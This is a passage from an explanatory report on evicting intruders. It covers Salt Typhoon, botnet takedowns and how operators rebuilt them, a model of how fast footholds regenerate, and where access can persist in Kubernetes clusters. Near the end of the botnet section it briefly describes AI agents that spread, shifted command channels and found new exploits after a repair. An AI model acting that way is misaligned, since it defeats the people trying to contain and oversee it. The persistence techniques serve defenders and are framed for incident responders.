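By May 2025 the industry was telling reporters that the intruders had gone. But in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025), Leatherman said they were "largely contained" and that he had received no signal that all the companies had fully removed them. Some companies were waiting to see whether the intruders resurfaced, and were still checking whether the group had built other ways in before staff closed the original one. Later that year Leatherman told CyberScoop that the group was "dormant" in the networks and "locked into the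 location they're in", which means it was contained but not evicted.

AT&T and Verizon say their networks are secure. Both hired Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, to assess those networks, and both say its work supports their claims, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert's Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*. Neither has let Congress see the assessments. In February 2026 Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a hearing with the two chief executives. Her letter, in the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, cites reports that the hackers are probably still inside US networks.

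A company may have legal or commercial reasons to keep a list of its weaknesses private, so the refusal does not show that the intruders remain. But it leaves outsiders with only the companies' word. CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports that Michael Machtinger, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said that month that the threat from the group was "still very, very much ongoing". He was talking about its operations in general, which he estimated had affected more than 80 countries, and did not say whether it was still inside AT&T or Verizon. No public evidence through November 2026 confirms that the group has been completely evicted from all nine companies.

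Even a complete eviction might not keep the group out if the company leaves weaknesses in its network. Machtinger said intruders still get in through the most basic ones. Gallagher found that in 2022 CISA commissioned a report that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, then withheld it from the public for four years. One weakness described in the report, in an old system that phone networks use to exchange signals, helped Salt Typhoon with early reconnaissance, though former officials said the group did not get in that way.

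### When responders contain at once

T-Mobile responded differently to what appears to have been the same group. In 2024, after months of looking for suspicious activity, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), early detection spared the company a wider breach.

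The intruders had come in through another telephone company's network, which connected to T-Mobile's. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) reports that they had impersonated a trusted router, a device that directs traffic between networks, at the edge of T-Mobile's system. They also got into some other routing equipment there. T-Mobile cut its connection to the other company too and then reported that it could see no attackers in its systems, as SecurityWeek noted at the time.

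PhoneArena (2026) reports that staff later turned the router back on in an isolated environment to study it, but by then it was too late to learn about the attackers. Because T-Mobile cut the router off so quickly, it may never know everything the intruders did there. It evidently accepted this to keep them away from its core network and its customers' calls and messages. The outcome seems better than at the other companies, although most of the evidence comes from T-Mobile, and TeleSemana found too little technical detail in the company's report to verify the extent of the attack.

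T-Mobile's choice reflects the main objection to scoping first, that the intruder continues to do harm while responders watch. Each day a spy can read more mail or a thief can copy more of the customer database, and evicting the thief later won't recover the copies. NIST's guide gives the same warning about delay. Leatherman's point about persistence also supports the objection, because an intruder given another month may build more footholds.

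Practitioners therefore don't apply the doctrine to every break-in. If an intruder has started to encrypt or delete files, responders disconnect the affected machines straight away, because protecting the data matters more than secrecy. They can also act early when they have caught the intruder at a point they can isolate, as T-Mobile did. This is riskier than it looks, because responders may be wrong about how far the intruder has got, as the ticket company's engineer was when she thought she was dealing with one pod.

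Defenders also have less reason to wait when the intruder already knows that the compromise has been discovered. In December 2020, after the SolarWinds compromise became public, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products immediately. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* summarises the order. The detailed eviction plan followed five months later. The agencies closed a known entry point first and then investigated the rest of the compromise. They did not assume that disconnecting Orion had removed intruders who had already moved further into their networks.

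This combination is often a sensible compromise. Responders can block the most damaging activity, such as copying a database, and leave the quieter footholds alone until they have found them all. The block will probably alert the intruder, so responders have to decide whether preventing the harm justifies that risk.

That decision depends heavily on how fast the intruder adds footholds. In the earlier example, two searches followed by one removal succeeded 95% of the time because the intruder added none in the meantime. If the intruder instead adds ten after the first search, only the second search can find them, and the chance of finding all 30 falls to 57%, slightly worse than the 59% for removing footholds after each search. Responders have time to search twice when a spy adds one foothold every few weeks, but an AI agent might add ten in an afternoon, which would weaken the case for waiting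 unless responders could also search much faster.

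## What do botnet takedowns show about networks that rebuild themselves?

Since the early 2000s, police and security companies have been fighting botnets, which add new machines by the thousand. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Its operators use the infected machines, called bots, to steal bank logins, send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails. Many also sell access to other criminals, who may install ransomware. Some of the software is a worm, which spreads from one machine to another without commands from the operators.

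Takedowns of botnets have left good records of how many machines stayed infected and how soon the operators returned.

### How defenders take down a botnet

Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told a US Senate subcommittee that prosecutors try to arrest botnet operators and also use court orders to dismantle the network (*Statement of Leslie R. Caldwell*, 2014). Arrests are often not enough, because operators tend to live abroad and an arrest does not clean machines that are already infected.

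A botnet takedown usually starts with servers and domains. A domain is a name, such as example.com, that a bot looks up to find its operators' server. If a court gives the police control of the domain, the bot's next request for instructions goes to a sinkhole, a server that the police or their partners run. The sinkhole stops the bot from receiving new orders from its operators and records the address of each machine that contacts it, but it does not remove the bot from those machines. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation sends such records to network owners in free nightly reports so that they can find their infected machines.

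Defenders can also send the bots a file that disables or deletes the malicious software. This works because bots are built to download and run whatever arrives through their command channel.

### Legal powers for remote clean-up

In the United States, the powers for redirecting traffic came first. Caldwell explained that two federal statutes let the government sue people who are committing fraud or wiretapping, and allow a court to order whatever action is needed to prevent further substantial injury. In 2014, prosecutors used both against GameOver Zeus, a botnet that intercepted bank logins. The court order allowed the FBI to redirect the bots and collect their addresses. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, nobody in law enforcement accessed the content of victims' computers. Caldwell pointed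 out that the statutes gave no clear power over a botnet that only flooded websites, since flooding is neither fraud nor wiretapping.

Deleting software from a stranger's computer is more intrusive, and the FBI has relied on search warrants to do it. A US judge could once issue most warrants only for property in the judge's own district, so a single warrant usually couldn't cover a botnet spread across the country. In December 2016 a change to the federal rules of criminal procedure allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. Courthouse News reported that the FBI used a warrant to uninstall the Qakbot malware in 2023.

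These operations are narrow by design. The Qakbot file removed Qakbot but left any other malware in place, including programs Qakbot had installed. If the ticket company had been a victim, the FBI would have removed one foothold, but the company would still have had to scope the intrusion and evict any other intruders.

### Infections that outlive their operators

Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008, shows that operators can regain access to a botnet if defenders cut them off but leave the machines infected. Each bot generated 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them. Defenders had to block all 250, because the operators needed to register only one to reach their bots. Companies and researchers formed a working group, reverse-engineered the formula behind the names, and began registering or blocking them in advance. The group made small errors twice in March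 2009, which let the operators update part of the network. The new version generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between bots.

The working group still cut the operators off from most of the network, and the operators eventually abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used more than five years of sinkhole records to track the infected machines. The worm kept spreading with nobody in charge, so infections did not peak until around the end of 2010. They then fell by about 0.9% a week in the median country, or 37% a year, a rate that halves the number of infected machines in about a year and a half. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines still had it.

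Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker any faster. Only a handful of the 62 countries studied had such a centre, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but they should have seen a large one. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others were soon infected again. Some providers may also have decided that a botnet without operators was not worth the expense of cleaning up. But a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other attackers too. About 15% of the addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole data.

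A takedown in August 2026 targeted Sality, an even older infection that first appeared in 2003. Sality attaches itself to program files and spreads when people share those files or plug in a USB drive. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that infections therefore regenerated without any effort from the operator. Sality was also a peer-to-peer botnet, whose bots passed orders to one another, so there was no central server to seize. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives Europol's estimate that up to a million machines were infected at the peak. CrowdStrike counted more than 15,000 by the time of the takedown.

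Each Sality bot kept a list of other bots and checked every 40 minutes that they were still online, but never verified who they were. CrowdStrike, a security company working with the FBI and other agencies, joined the network with its own machines, then removed the real bots from these lists and put sinkholes in their place. The operator could not fix the weakness, because an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Police in several countries seized or took action against the domains that supplied new malware, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

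The operator can no longer give orders, but CrowdStrike warns that malware already on the machines remains active and that owners need to remove it. Sality never needed orders to spread, so machines cut off from the operator can presumably still infect others.

### Operators who start again

The operation against GameOver Zeus resembled the coordinated evictions that CISA recommends. The botnet had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, which communicated peer to peer. If a bot lost contact with the others, it fell back on a weekly list of 1,000 domain names. Defenders attacked all three layers of the control network at the same time on 30 May 2014, so the operators had no working layer from which to repair the others.

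The GameOver Zeus takedown worked. In July, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active bots were out of the criminals' control. CRN's *DOJ* reports that the number of infected machines fell from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July. The decline was about 8% a week, roughly nine times Conficker's median rate. The comparison slightly favors GameOver Zeus because the machines that are easiest to clean are cleaned first, but publicity and quick warnings to owners probably helped too.

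Three days after that second count, Dell SecureWorks found spam carrying a new version of GameOver Zeus. Defenders still controlled the old network, so the operators had to build another from nothing. They dropped the peer-to-peer design and had each bot generate 1,000 domain names a day. When Dell SecureWorks took over one of those names, 177 infected machines contacted it within twelve hours. The new botnet was tiny compared with the old one, though Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reported steady growth over the following two weeks.

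The operators of Lumma, a password-stealing program they rented to other criminals, reacted much faster. Microsoft had found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months. In May 2025 the company led an action against about 2,300 of Lumma's domains, while the Justice Department seized the websites customers used to access the service. A day after the first seizures, the operators told customers about three replacement sites, which the department seized the next day. By July, the security company Trend Micro had reported that Lumma's activity was nearly back to its usual level.

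A botnet can also return through the same weakness it first exploited. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used the KV botnet to disguise attacks on US critical infrastructure as traffic from ordinary homes and small offices. The botnet was mostly old Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete the malware from hundreds of US routers and block their contact with the operators. The Justice Department warned that the block would last only until the owner restarted the router, which would then be open to reinfection. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen saw the operators try to rebuild the botnet within days. That attempt seems to have failed, but in November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was again taking over the same kinds of router.

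Emotet returned even though police had removed it from infected computers. It had infected about 1.6 million computers in the nine and a half months before its takedown in January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police took over its servers and replaced the malware with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. This cut the computers off from the operators. Police also used the servers to send a command to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

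*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) dates Emotet's reappearance to 15 November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that the operators got their first new machines from the gang behind TrickBot, a separate botnet. They therefore did not need to start with spam. TrickBot had survived its own takedown in 2020, after which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims. The police operation against Emotet had removed its footholds thoroughly but did not cover TrickBot's.

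Qakbot's operators continued other attacks after losing their botnet's servers in August 2023. Krebs on Security (2023) described the international operation to seize the servers and quietly remove the malware. *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, from the Justice Department, reported that the FBI identified over 700,000 infected computers and sent them an uninstaller. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that the same criminals had been running a separate ransomware campaign since early August and continued it after the takedown. The researchers concluded that the FBI had not affected the systems used to send phishing emails, which trick people into opening malicious files. SC Media reported that Microsoft saw a small new Qakbot campaign begin on 11 December. In 2025 the Justice Department charged the alleged leader and said the group had also turned to methods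 that needed no botnet, such as flooding a company with spam and then tricking its employees.

| Botnet | Takedown | What defenders left | First reported return or attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Early 2009 | Infected machines, still spreading the worm | None by the original operators |
| GameOver Zeus | 30 May 2014 | Operators and a supplier of spam | 6 weeks |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Operators and a partner gang's botnet | About 10 months |
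| Qakbot | August 2023 | Operators and their phishing systems | 15 weeks |
| KV | December 2023 | Operators and routers with known flaws | A few days |
| Lumma | May 2025 | Operators and paying customers | 1 day |

The measured time between a takedown and a botnet's return depends partly on when researchers noticed it, and operators may first try to rebuild long before the botnet fully recovers. But the number of machines cleaned does not predict how soon a botnet returns. Emotet and Qakbot had the most thorough clean-ups, and both came back because people who knew how to rebuild them were still free and could still reach new victims.

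Takedowns still gave victims a reprieve, which lasted ten months in Emotet's case, and prosecutors have continued to use them. In March 2026, authorities seized the infrastructure of four botnets that had hijacked a combined three million devices, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, reports that authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers in November.

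### A worm that spread through stolen credentials

Most of these botnets ran on people's computers. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, is closer to the ticket company's problem because it used credentials to spread. It attacked npm, a public library where programmers download packages of code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for tokens and cloud keys. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it logged in as that developer and added itself to the developer's other packages. Anyone who then installed those packages could spread the worm further.

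CISA counted more than 500 compromised npm packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the Shai-Hulud worm. This protected people who had not yet installed an infected version, but it did not secure the credentials the worm had already copied. The worm had posted many of these publicly, where anyone could use them. CISA told developers to replace all their credentials immediately and go back to package versions released before 16 September.

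During the clean-up, GitHub could delete a bad package centrally within minutes of finding it, but each victim had to work out which keys had been on which machine and replace them at every service that accepted them. If a developer deleted the package but kept the old npm token, the worm could have used that token to return.

In November 2025 a second version infected hundreds more packages and created more than 25,000 public repositories of stolen data. The following month, long after the packages had been removed from npm, thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet. The company traced the theft to a malicious version of its browser extension, which the attacker had published with credentials that the company believed the November wave had exposed.

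Criminals have since combined credential theft with a botnet's resilience. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how defenders, in May 2026, disrupted a botnet that targeted software developers. The botnet had four command channels. One of them read server addresses from a public blockchain, a shared record that no court or company can edit.

### When removal keeps pace with regeneration

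A simple model shows why the speed of removal matters so much. Suppose that each foothold leads to *b* new ones an hour on average, and that responders remove each existing foothold at a rate of *m* an hour. With *N* footholds, the intruder gains *bN* an hour and loses *mN*, so the number changes at a rate of (*b* − *m*)*N*. Starting from *N*₀ footholds, the expected number after *t* hours is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp((*b* − *m*)*t*).

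The number of footholds grows exponentially if *b* is greater than *m* and shrinks exponentially if *m* is greater. Suppose an intruder at the ticket company has 10 footholds and *b* is 0.5, so each foothold produces a new one every two hours. If *m* is 0.4, so a foothold lasts two and a half hours on average, the company can expect about 110 footholds after a day. If the responders remove each foothold 50 minutes sooner on average, *m* is 0.6 and the company can expect about 1.

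If footholds are created and removed at random at these rates, there is an 85% chance that none are left and a 15% chance that some are. The average is 1 because the cases where some are left average about six.

| New footholds per foothold per hour (*b*) | Removal rate per hour (*m*) | Expected after 24 hours, from 10 | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 45% |
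| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Almost 0 | Over 99.9% |

Halving the rate of creation helps the slower team about as much as a 50% increase in its speed. This supports containment measures such as forbidding new identities, even when they remove nothing. A team with only a narrow advantage also takes longer to finish. At *m* = 0.6 it needs about 51 hours to reach a 99% chance of clearing everything, compared with about 12 hours at *m* = 1.0.

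The model assumes that both rates stay constant, that all footholds are alike and act independently, that each can produce more, and that the intruder never runs out of places to put them. Asghari and colleagues tried more elaborate epidemic models on Conficker and decided against them, partly because constant rates are hard to believe over six years. Constant rates are more plausible over the days an eviction lasts, but responders would still struggle to estimate *b* and *m* while the intruder was active, because a count of footholds over time shows only the difference between the two rates.

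The least realistic assumption is that responders can remove ten times as many footholds an hour when there are ten times as many to remove. Suppose a real team can remove only six an hour in total, while each foothold still creates new ones at a rate of *b* = 0.5 an hour. If the team starts when there are 10 footholds, the intruder creates five an hour and the team finishes in under four hours on average. If it starts when there are 14, the intruder creates seven an hour and the team falls further behind, with more than 300 footholds left ten hours later. The two rates are equal at 12 footholds, so a short delay at the start can decide whether the team succeeds.

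The model also assumes that responders will eventually find every foothold. A hidden foothold has a removal rate of zero, however fast the team removes the others. If staff remove nine of the ten and then stop, the last one can grow back to ten in less than five hours. This is why CISA's plan calls for removing everything at once and monitoring afterwards.

### How far the comparison holds for an AI agent

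Like a botnet, the agents at Hugging Face shared one method of entry and kept moving their command channel. As with Conficker, cutting them off contained them but did not remove them.

A botnet, however, runs fixed code. Defenders could work out Conficker's domain names in advance, and one weakness in Sality was still there after 20 years. An agent can choose a different method when the last one fails. OpenAI repaired its package store and resumed testing, and within about a day new agents were exploiting flaws that the repair had missed. A block that would stop every copy of a worm may therefore stop an agent only until it finds another method.

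People also do most of a botnet's rebuilding. GameOver Zeus returned after six weeks and Emotet after ten months, the time their operators took to write new code, set up servers and find partners. An agent could do some of this work during the response, so defenders should not expect a pause of weeks. The one day that Lumma's human operators took is probably a better guide.

Remote clean-up would be less useful against an agent. The Qakbot uninstaller worked because every bot ran the same program and took commands through the same channel. An agent's footholds might be a token, a false identity and a workload definition, none of which could run an uninstaller.

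In other ways, a company facing an agent is better placed than the defenders in these cases. Conficker lasted for years because a million owners each had to clean a machine, and many didn't know it was infected or didn't care. The ticket company owns its whole account and can order every credential replaced in one afternoon. If a provider runs the agent's model, cutting off the agent's access could stop most regeneration at once. With *b* at zero, even the slower team, at *m* = 0.4, would have a better than 99.9% chance of clearing all ten footholds within a day, as long as it could find them. The team would also have to delete the intruder's workload definitions, because a Kubernetes controller can replace a pod without the model.

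## Where can access survive in a Kubernetes cluster?

Kubernetes can restore an intruder's pod without the intruder's help, because it creates most pods from a chain of stored records. For a service that runs all the time, such as the ticket page, the record is usually a Deployment, which describes the pods the company wants and how many. For a scheduled task, such as a nightly backup, it is a CronJob. At each scheduled time, one controller creates a Job from the CronJob, and another, the Job controller, requests the pods that do the work. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the Job controller sends the API server requests to create or remove pods rather than running them itself, and other parts of the control plane do the rest.

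Deleting a pod leaves the records above it in place, so a controller requests another, as the ticket company's engineer found. Deleting the Job works only until the CronJob's next scheduled run. Responders therefore have to trace a suspicious pod back to the record at the top of the chain and delete or correct that record. If it describes one of the company's own services, the AWS guide *Incident response and forensics* advises fixing the flaw, then starting a corrected workload and deleting the old one. An intruder's workload needs no replacement, so responders can delete it once they have saved the evidence.

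The top of the chain may be outside the cluster. Many companies add a controller, such as Argo CD, that keeps the cluster matched to files in a code repository. If an intruder has changed those files, the controller can restore the change each time responders remove it from the cluster.

### Checklists and the audit log

Two public catalogues help responders decide where to look. Microsoft's *Threat Matrix for Kubernetes* lists six techniques for persistence, and the containers matrix in MITRE ATT&CK lists seven. MITRE drew on Microsoft's matrix, published in 2020, but Microsoft's *Mitigate threats with the new threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2022) notes that some of Microsoft's techniques have no equivalent in MITRE's. A team that checks every entry in both has covered the known methods but hasn't ruled out others.

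For most entries, the best record is the audit log, where the API server records who made each request, from which address, and what it changed. For a new pod, the log can include the full definition submitted. But NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022) warns that Kubernetes keeps no audit log by default. Letailleur (2026), in *AWS EKS forensics*, describes the same problem on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, where all five types of control-plane log are off until the customer turns them on. Amazon's threat-detection service reads its own copy of the audit data, so a company can receive an alert about a strange pod but have no log showing what else its creator did.

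### Workloads and scheduled jobs

Kubernetes stores workload records in etcd, so they survive pod and node restarts. One kind of workload, the DaemonSet, runs a copy of a pod on every node. MITRE ATT&CK notes that this includes nodes added later, so a company could replace every machine in the cluster and still find the intruder's pod on all the new ones.

A scheduled job may have no pod between runs, so responders who look only at what is running can miss it. They also need to read the list of CronJobs and the audit entries for their creation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021) recommends comparing new jobs with a baseline of normal ones. NSA and CISA warn that attackers copy an organisation's naming conventions, which makes names a poor guide. The agencies suggest comparing a suspect container image's identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from its contents) with those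 of the valid image.

Deleting the record at the top of the chain removes an intruder's workload. If the intruder has altered one of the company's own workloads, responders have to restore a definition they trust.

### Permissions and service accounts

In Kubernetes, a role lists what its holder may do, and a binding gives that role to a user or service account. Both are stored records that remain after a pod is deleted. MITRE's entry on additional cluster roles, which the security firm Glexia reproduces, describes an intruder adding a binding for an account they already control.

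NSA and CISA explain that these roles can only add permissions and that there are no rules for denying them. A responder therefore has to revoke a false grant by finding and deleting every binding that gives the account access. The audit log helps because, according to Letailleur, an entry for a changed role can include its new rules.

Stolen tokens are different because they add nothing to the cluster. In 2022 Microsoft added service accounts to its list of persistence techniques, because an intruder may create a new account or keep an existing account's token for later use from inside or outside the cluster. If the intruder keeps an existing token, the list of accounts will look normal, and the sign to look for is in the audit log, where a familiar account makes requests it has never made before or sends them from an unfamiliar address.

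Google Cloud advises removing an illegitimate pod together with the bindings and service accounts it used. The company's own service accounts have to stay, so responders replace their credentials. How soon the old credentials stop working depends on the type of token. If an intruder has obtained a certificate from the cluster, Google Cloud says staff must rotate the cluster's credentials to invalidate it.

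Kubernetes usually relies on an outside service to authenticate human users, so deleting a user's permissions in the cluster leaves a stolen login working wherever else that service is trusted. AWS's *Remediating EKS Protection findings* directs responders to replace the user's credentials in the identity provider or cloud account, and then to replace any secrets that user could read.

### Admission controls

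Some admission controllers can alter a request, as well as accept or refuse it, before the API server stores the result. If an intruder has added one of these, the cluster may store a compromised version of a clean definition that a responder submits.

Microsoft maps the use of a malicious admission controller to MITRE's "Event Triggered Execution" because the intruder's code runs whenever a matching request arrives. The cluster stores the controller's registration, so restarting pods doesn't remove it. NSA and CISA list changes to admission settings among the events that should trigger an alert. Responders can also compare the definition they submitted with the one the cluster stored to look for unexpected changes.

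Responders need to remove the admission controller's registration and the program behind it before redeploying other workloads. Microsoft also lists a malicious admission controller as a way to steal credentials, so they need to replace any secret that passed through it.

### Nodes

A container's files normally disappear with it. Microsoft's matrix includes a setting that lets a container write to the node's disk, where anything an intruder writes remains after the pod is gone. MITRE also covers services on the node that restart a container automatically.

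Responders who work only through the control plane can fail to remove static pods. The kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node, starts a static pod from a file on that node's disk. The API server displays a copy of the pod, but deleting the copy does not stop the pod itself. Letailleur found that static pods are clearly identifiable in the audit log, because the kubelet creates the copy using the node's identity and labels its source as a file. Some clusters have legitimate static pods, so responders still have to check what each one is for.

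Replacing the node removes all of this at once. AWS tells responders to isolate the affected pod and save evidence first, then review the service accounts of every pod on the node and rotate them if needed. The review covers every pod because the node holds all their tokens, including those of pods the intruder never touched. In one mode of EKS, Amazon replaces each node within 21 days anyway. That limits how long a file on a node can last, but an intruder can still do a lot in that time.

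### Images and build pipelines

Every new container starts from an image, a stored package of its files, and companies keep their images in a registry. Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021) notes that MITRE's catalogue covered planting a malicious image in a registry even before it had a matrix for containers. A planted image survives restarts, new nodes and even a new cluster, because the cluster downloads it again each time.

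Registry logs show who uploaded an image and when. If responders find a compromised image, AWS advises them to stop using it and remove it from the registry. They should then find and isolate every pod that runs it, replace credentials, save evidence and delete the pods. Removing the image first prevents replacement pods from downloading it, although a node may still have a saved copy.

The registry gets its images from a build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into running software. An intruder who controls the pipeline can produce a new bad image after each clean-up. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes compromised npm packages that added a workflow and a runner, the program that carries out build jobs, to a victim's GitHub account to keep access. It also describes attackers who used language models to help steal credentials. They abused the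 trust that lets a build service log in to the cloud, and went from a developer's own environment to full control of a cloud account in under 72 hours.

Responders should be able to find added workflows and runners in the repository history and build logs. They delete these, check which outside services the cloud trusts, and replace the credentials the pipeline could use. They then rebuild the images from source code that staff have reviewed.

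### The surrounding cloud account

A pod can often reach the cloud's metadata service, which supplies information about the machine and sometimes short-lived cloud credentials. NSA and CISA warn that an intruder can use those credentials to gain wider access to the cloud. Any identity, key or machine the intruder creates there will survive even if the whole cluster is deleted.

A cloud identity can also give access to the cluster. On EKS, the identity that created a cluster becomes its built-in administrator. An intruder who holds that identity can still log in as administrator after the company removes every bad record from the cluster.

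The cloud account's log shows requests made with a node's stolen credentials. According to Letailleur, one strong sign of theft is a node's identity making requests from an address outside the company's network. Cutting the node's network connection won't stop these requests, so responders have to revoke the credentials.

Google Cloud tells security teams to look for unfamiliar resources and service accounts, and to delete resources created with unauthorised accounts. If a company runs its own AI agents in the cloud, the search includes the agents' identities and the running instances they belong to. Google recommends disabling a suspicious service account before deleting it, so that staff can switch it back on if it turns out to be legitimate.

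### Compromised clusters

A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 involved several of these layers. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, linked it to a North Korean state-sponsored group. The intruders tricked a developer with a targeted email, took over their workstation, and used an open cloud session to start a pod in the exchange's production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a powerful service account that the exchange used to manage the cluster. With that token, the intruders read secrets, planted a backdoor in a production pod and moved into the wider cloud account. They eventually stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

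Once the intruders had stolen the token, they no longer needed the first pod, so deleting it would not have evicted them. A full eviction had to cover the developer's workstation, the token, the backdoor and the cloud credentials. Unit 42 does not describe how the exchange did this, so the case is better evidence of how footholds spread than of how to remove them.

Access can spread to hundreds of nodes. Wiz's *Cryptojacking campaign targeting K8s clusters* (2026) reports that attackers compromised thousands of Linux machines between 13 and 23 June, mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and used stolen service account tokens to reach more than 300 additional nodes. Inspecting those nodes by hand, at one hour each, would take an engineer over seven weeks of full-time work, which is a strong reason to replace them automatically.

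Access can also last a long time without visible activity. Red Sky Alliance's *P2Pinfect* reports that the security group FortiGuard Labs found the P2PInfect botnet in Google-hosted Kubernetes clusters at several companies, in one case over six months. The botnet had entered through exposed databases and had not delivered any further malware. It may have used the same databases to reinfect the clusters after a restart, so a single copy may not have survived the full six months.

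Most figures on how common such compromises are come from security vendors. Unit 42 saw suspicious activity related to possible theft of service account tokens in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. It also saw Kubernetes-related attacks rise 282% over a year, though this may partly reflect better detection. Google Cloud found that exposed control panels and interfaces accounted for 4.9% of break-ins to its customers' systems in the second half of 2025, down from 11.8% in the first half. Flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5%. These figures cover all Google Cloud services and only a subset of incidents, but they suggest that hiding a cluster's control panel from the internet addresses only a small part of the problem.

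### Saving evidence before removal

When Kubernetes replaces a failed pod, the old pod's memory and changed files disappear. Responders have to save the evidence they need for scoping before they delete anything, and sometimes before Kubernetes replaces a pod automatically.

| Evidence | After deleting the pod | After replacing the node |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and running processes | Lost | Lost |
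| Files changed inside the container | Lost | Lost |
| The pod's logs, if only on the node | May be lost | Lost |
| Files on the node's own disk | Usually kept | Lost unless copied |
| Logs already sent outside the cluster | Kept | Kept |
| The cloud account's log of requests | Kept | Kept |

AWS starts by isolating the pod and its node from the network and removing their cloud permissions where this is safe. Staff then stop Kubernetes from placing new pods on the node and protect the node from deletion, because an intruder may try to destroy it to hide what happened. They copy the node's memory, record its processes and network connections, save the state of the containers, pause the affected container and copy the disks. They redeploy the workload only after completing these steps.

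Automatic repair can interrupt the work at several points. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* advises taking the node out of its managed group, because the cloud may otherwise treat an isolated machine as unhealthy and recreate it. Letailleur recommends keeping a pod's health checks working during isolation for the same reason. Kubernetes can save a running container's state to a file without stopping the container, but in August 2026 this feature did not work on Amazon's standard EKS machines.

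Sources disagree somewhat about when deletion should come first. NSA and CISA suggest that a company could automatically remove a pod that starts requesting other pods, so that Kubernetes replaces it with a clean one while staff investigate. Letailleur calls deletion "the reflex to avoid". Automatic removal makes sense if the pod's definition is clean and its logs are already stored elsewhere, because it interrupts the attack quickly and destroys less evidence. If the definition came from the intruder, removal destroys evidence and Kubernetes starts the same program again.

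Google Cloud adds that an intruder who notices the investigation may delete data or destroy workloads. In that case, it may be better to delete the compromised workload immediately and accept the loss of evidence. CanisterWorm, which Unit 42 reported in 2026, is an example of malware that has components for erasing data, and it also uses decentralised command and control.

NSA and CISA's advice to send logs outside the cluster makes this choice easier. They recommend letting the cluster add to the outside store but not change or delete what is there, so an intruder who controls the cluster cannot erase the history. Even good audit logs miss most commands run inside a container, because they record only requests to the API server. Seeing those commands requires a separate monitoring tool that was running at the time.

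### Cleaning or rebuilding

Cleaning means finding and reversing each change an intruder made, while rebuilding means replacing a component with one built from a source the intruder could not have altered. Nodes are the easiest part to rebuild because they should hold little that isn't stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replaced its compromised nodes this way. But a new node in an old cluster is managed by the same control plane, so any bad workload, binding or admission controller remains in effect.

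The alternative is to create a new cluster and redeploy everything from reviewed files. At the ticket company, the intruder's workload never appeared in the code repository, so a new cluster built from that repository would not contain it, even if nobody had noticed it in the old one.

Recreating the cluster from source code takes a lot of work if staff have made years of undocumented changes directly in it. Restoring etcd from a backup is quicker, but the backup has to be older than the break-in. Customer data cannot be recreated from source code, so somebody has to check it and move it across.

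Cleaning the existing cluster is reasonable when complete logs show that the intruder had narrow permissions and made few changes. If the intruder had administrator rights or could write to etcd, responders have little reason to trust any record in the cluster, and building a new one is safer. NSA and CISA say that write access to etcd could give control of the entire cluster. Missing logs are also a reason to rebuild, because the team cannot know what it would have to clean.

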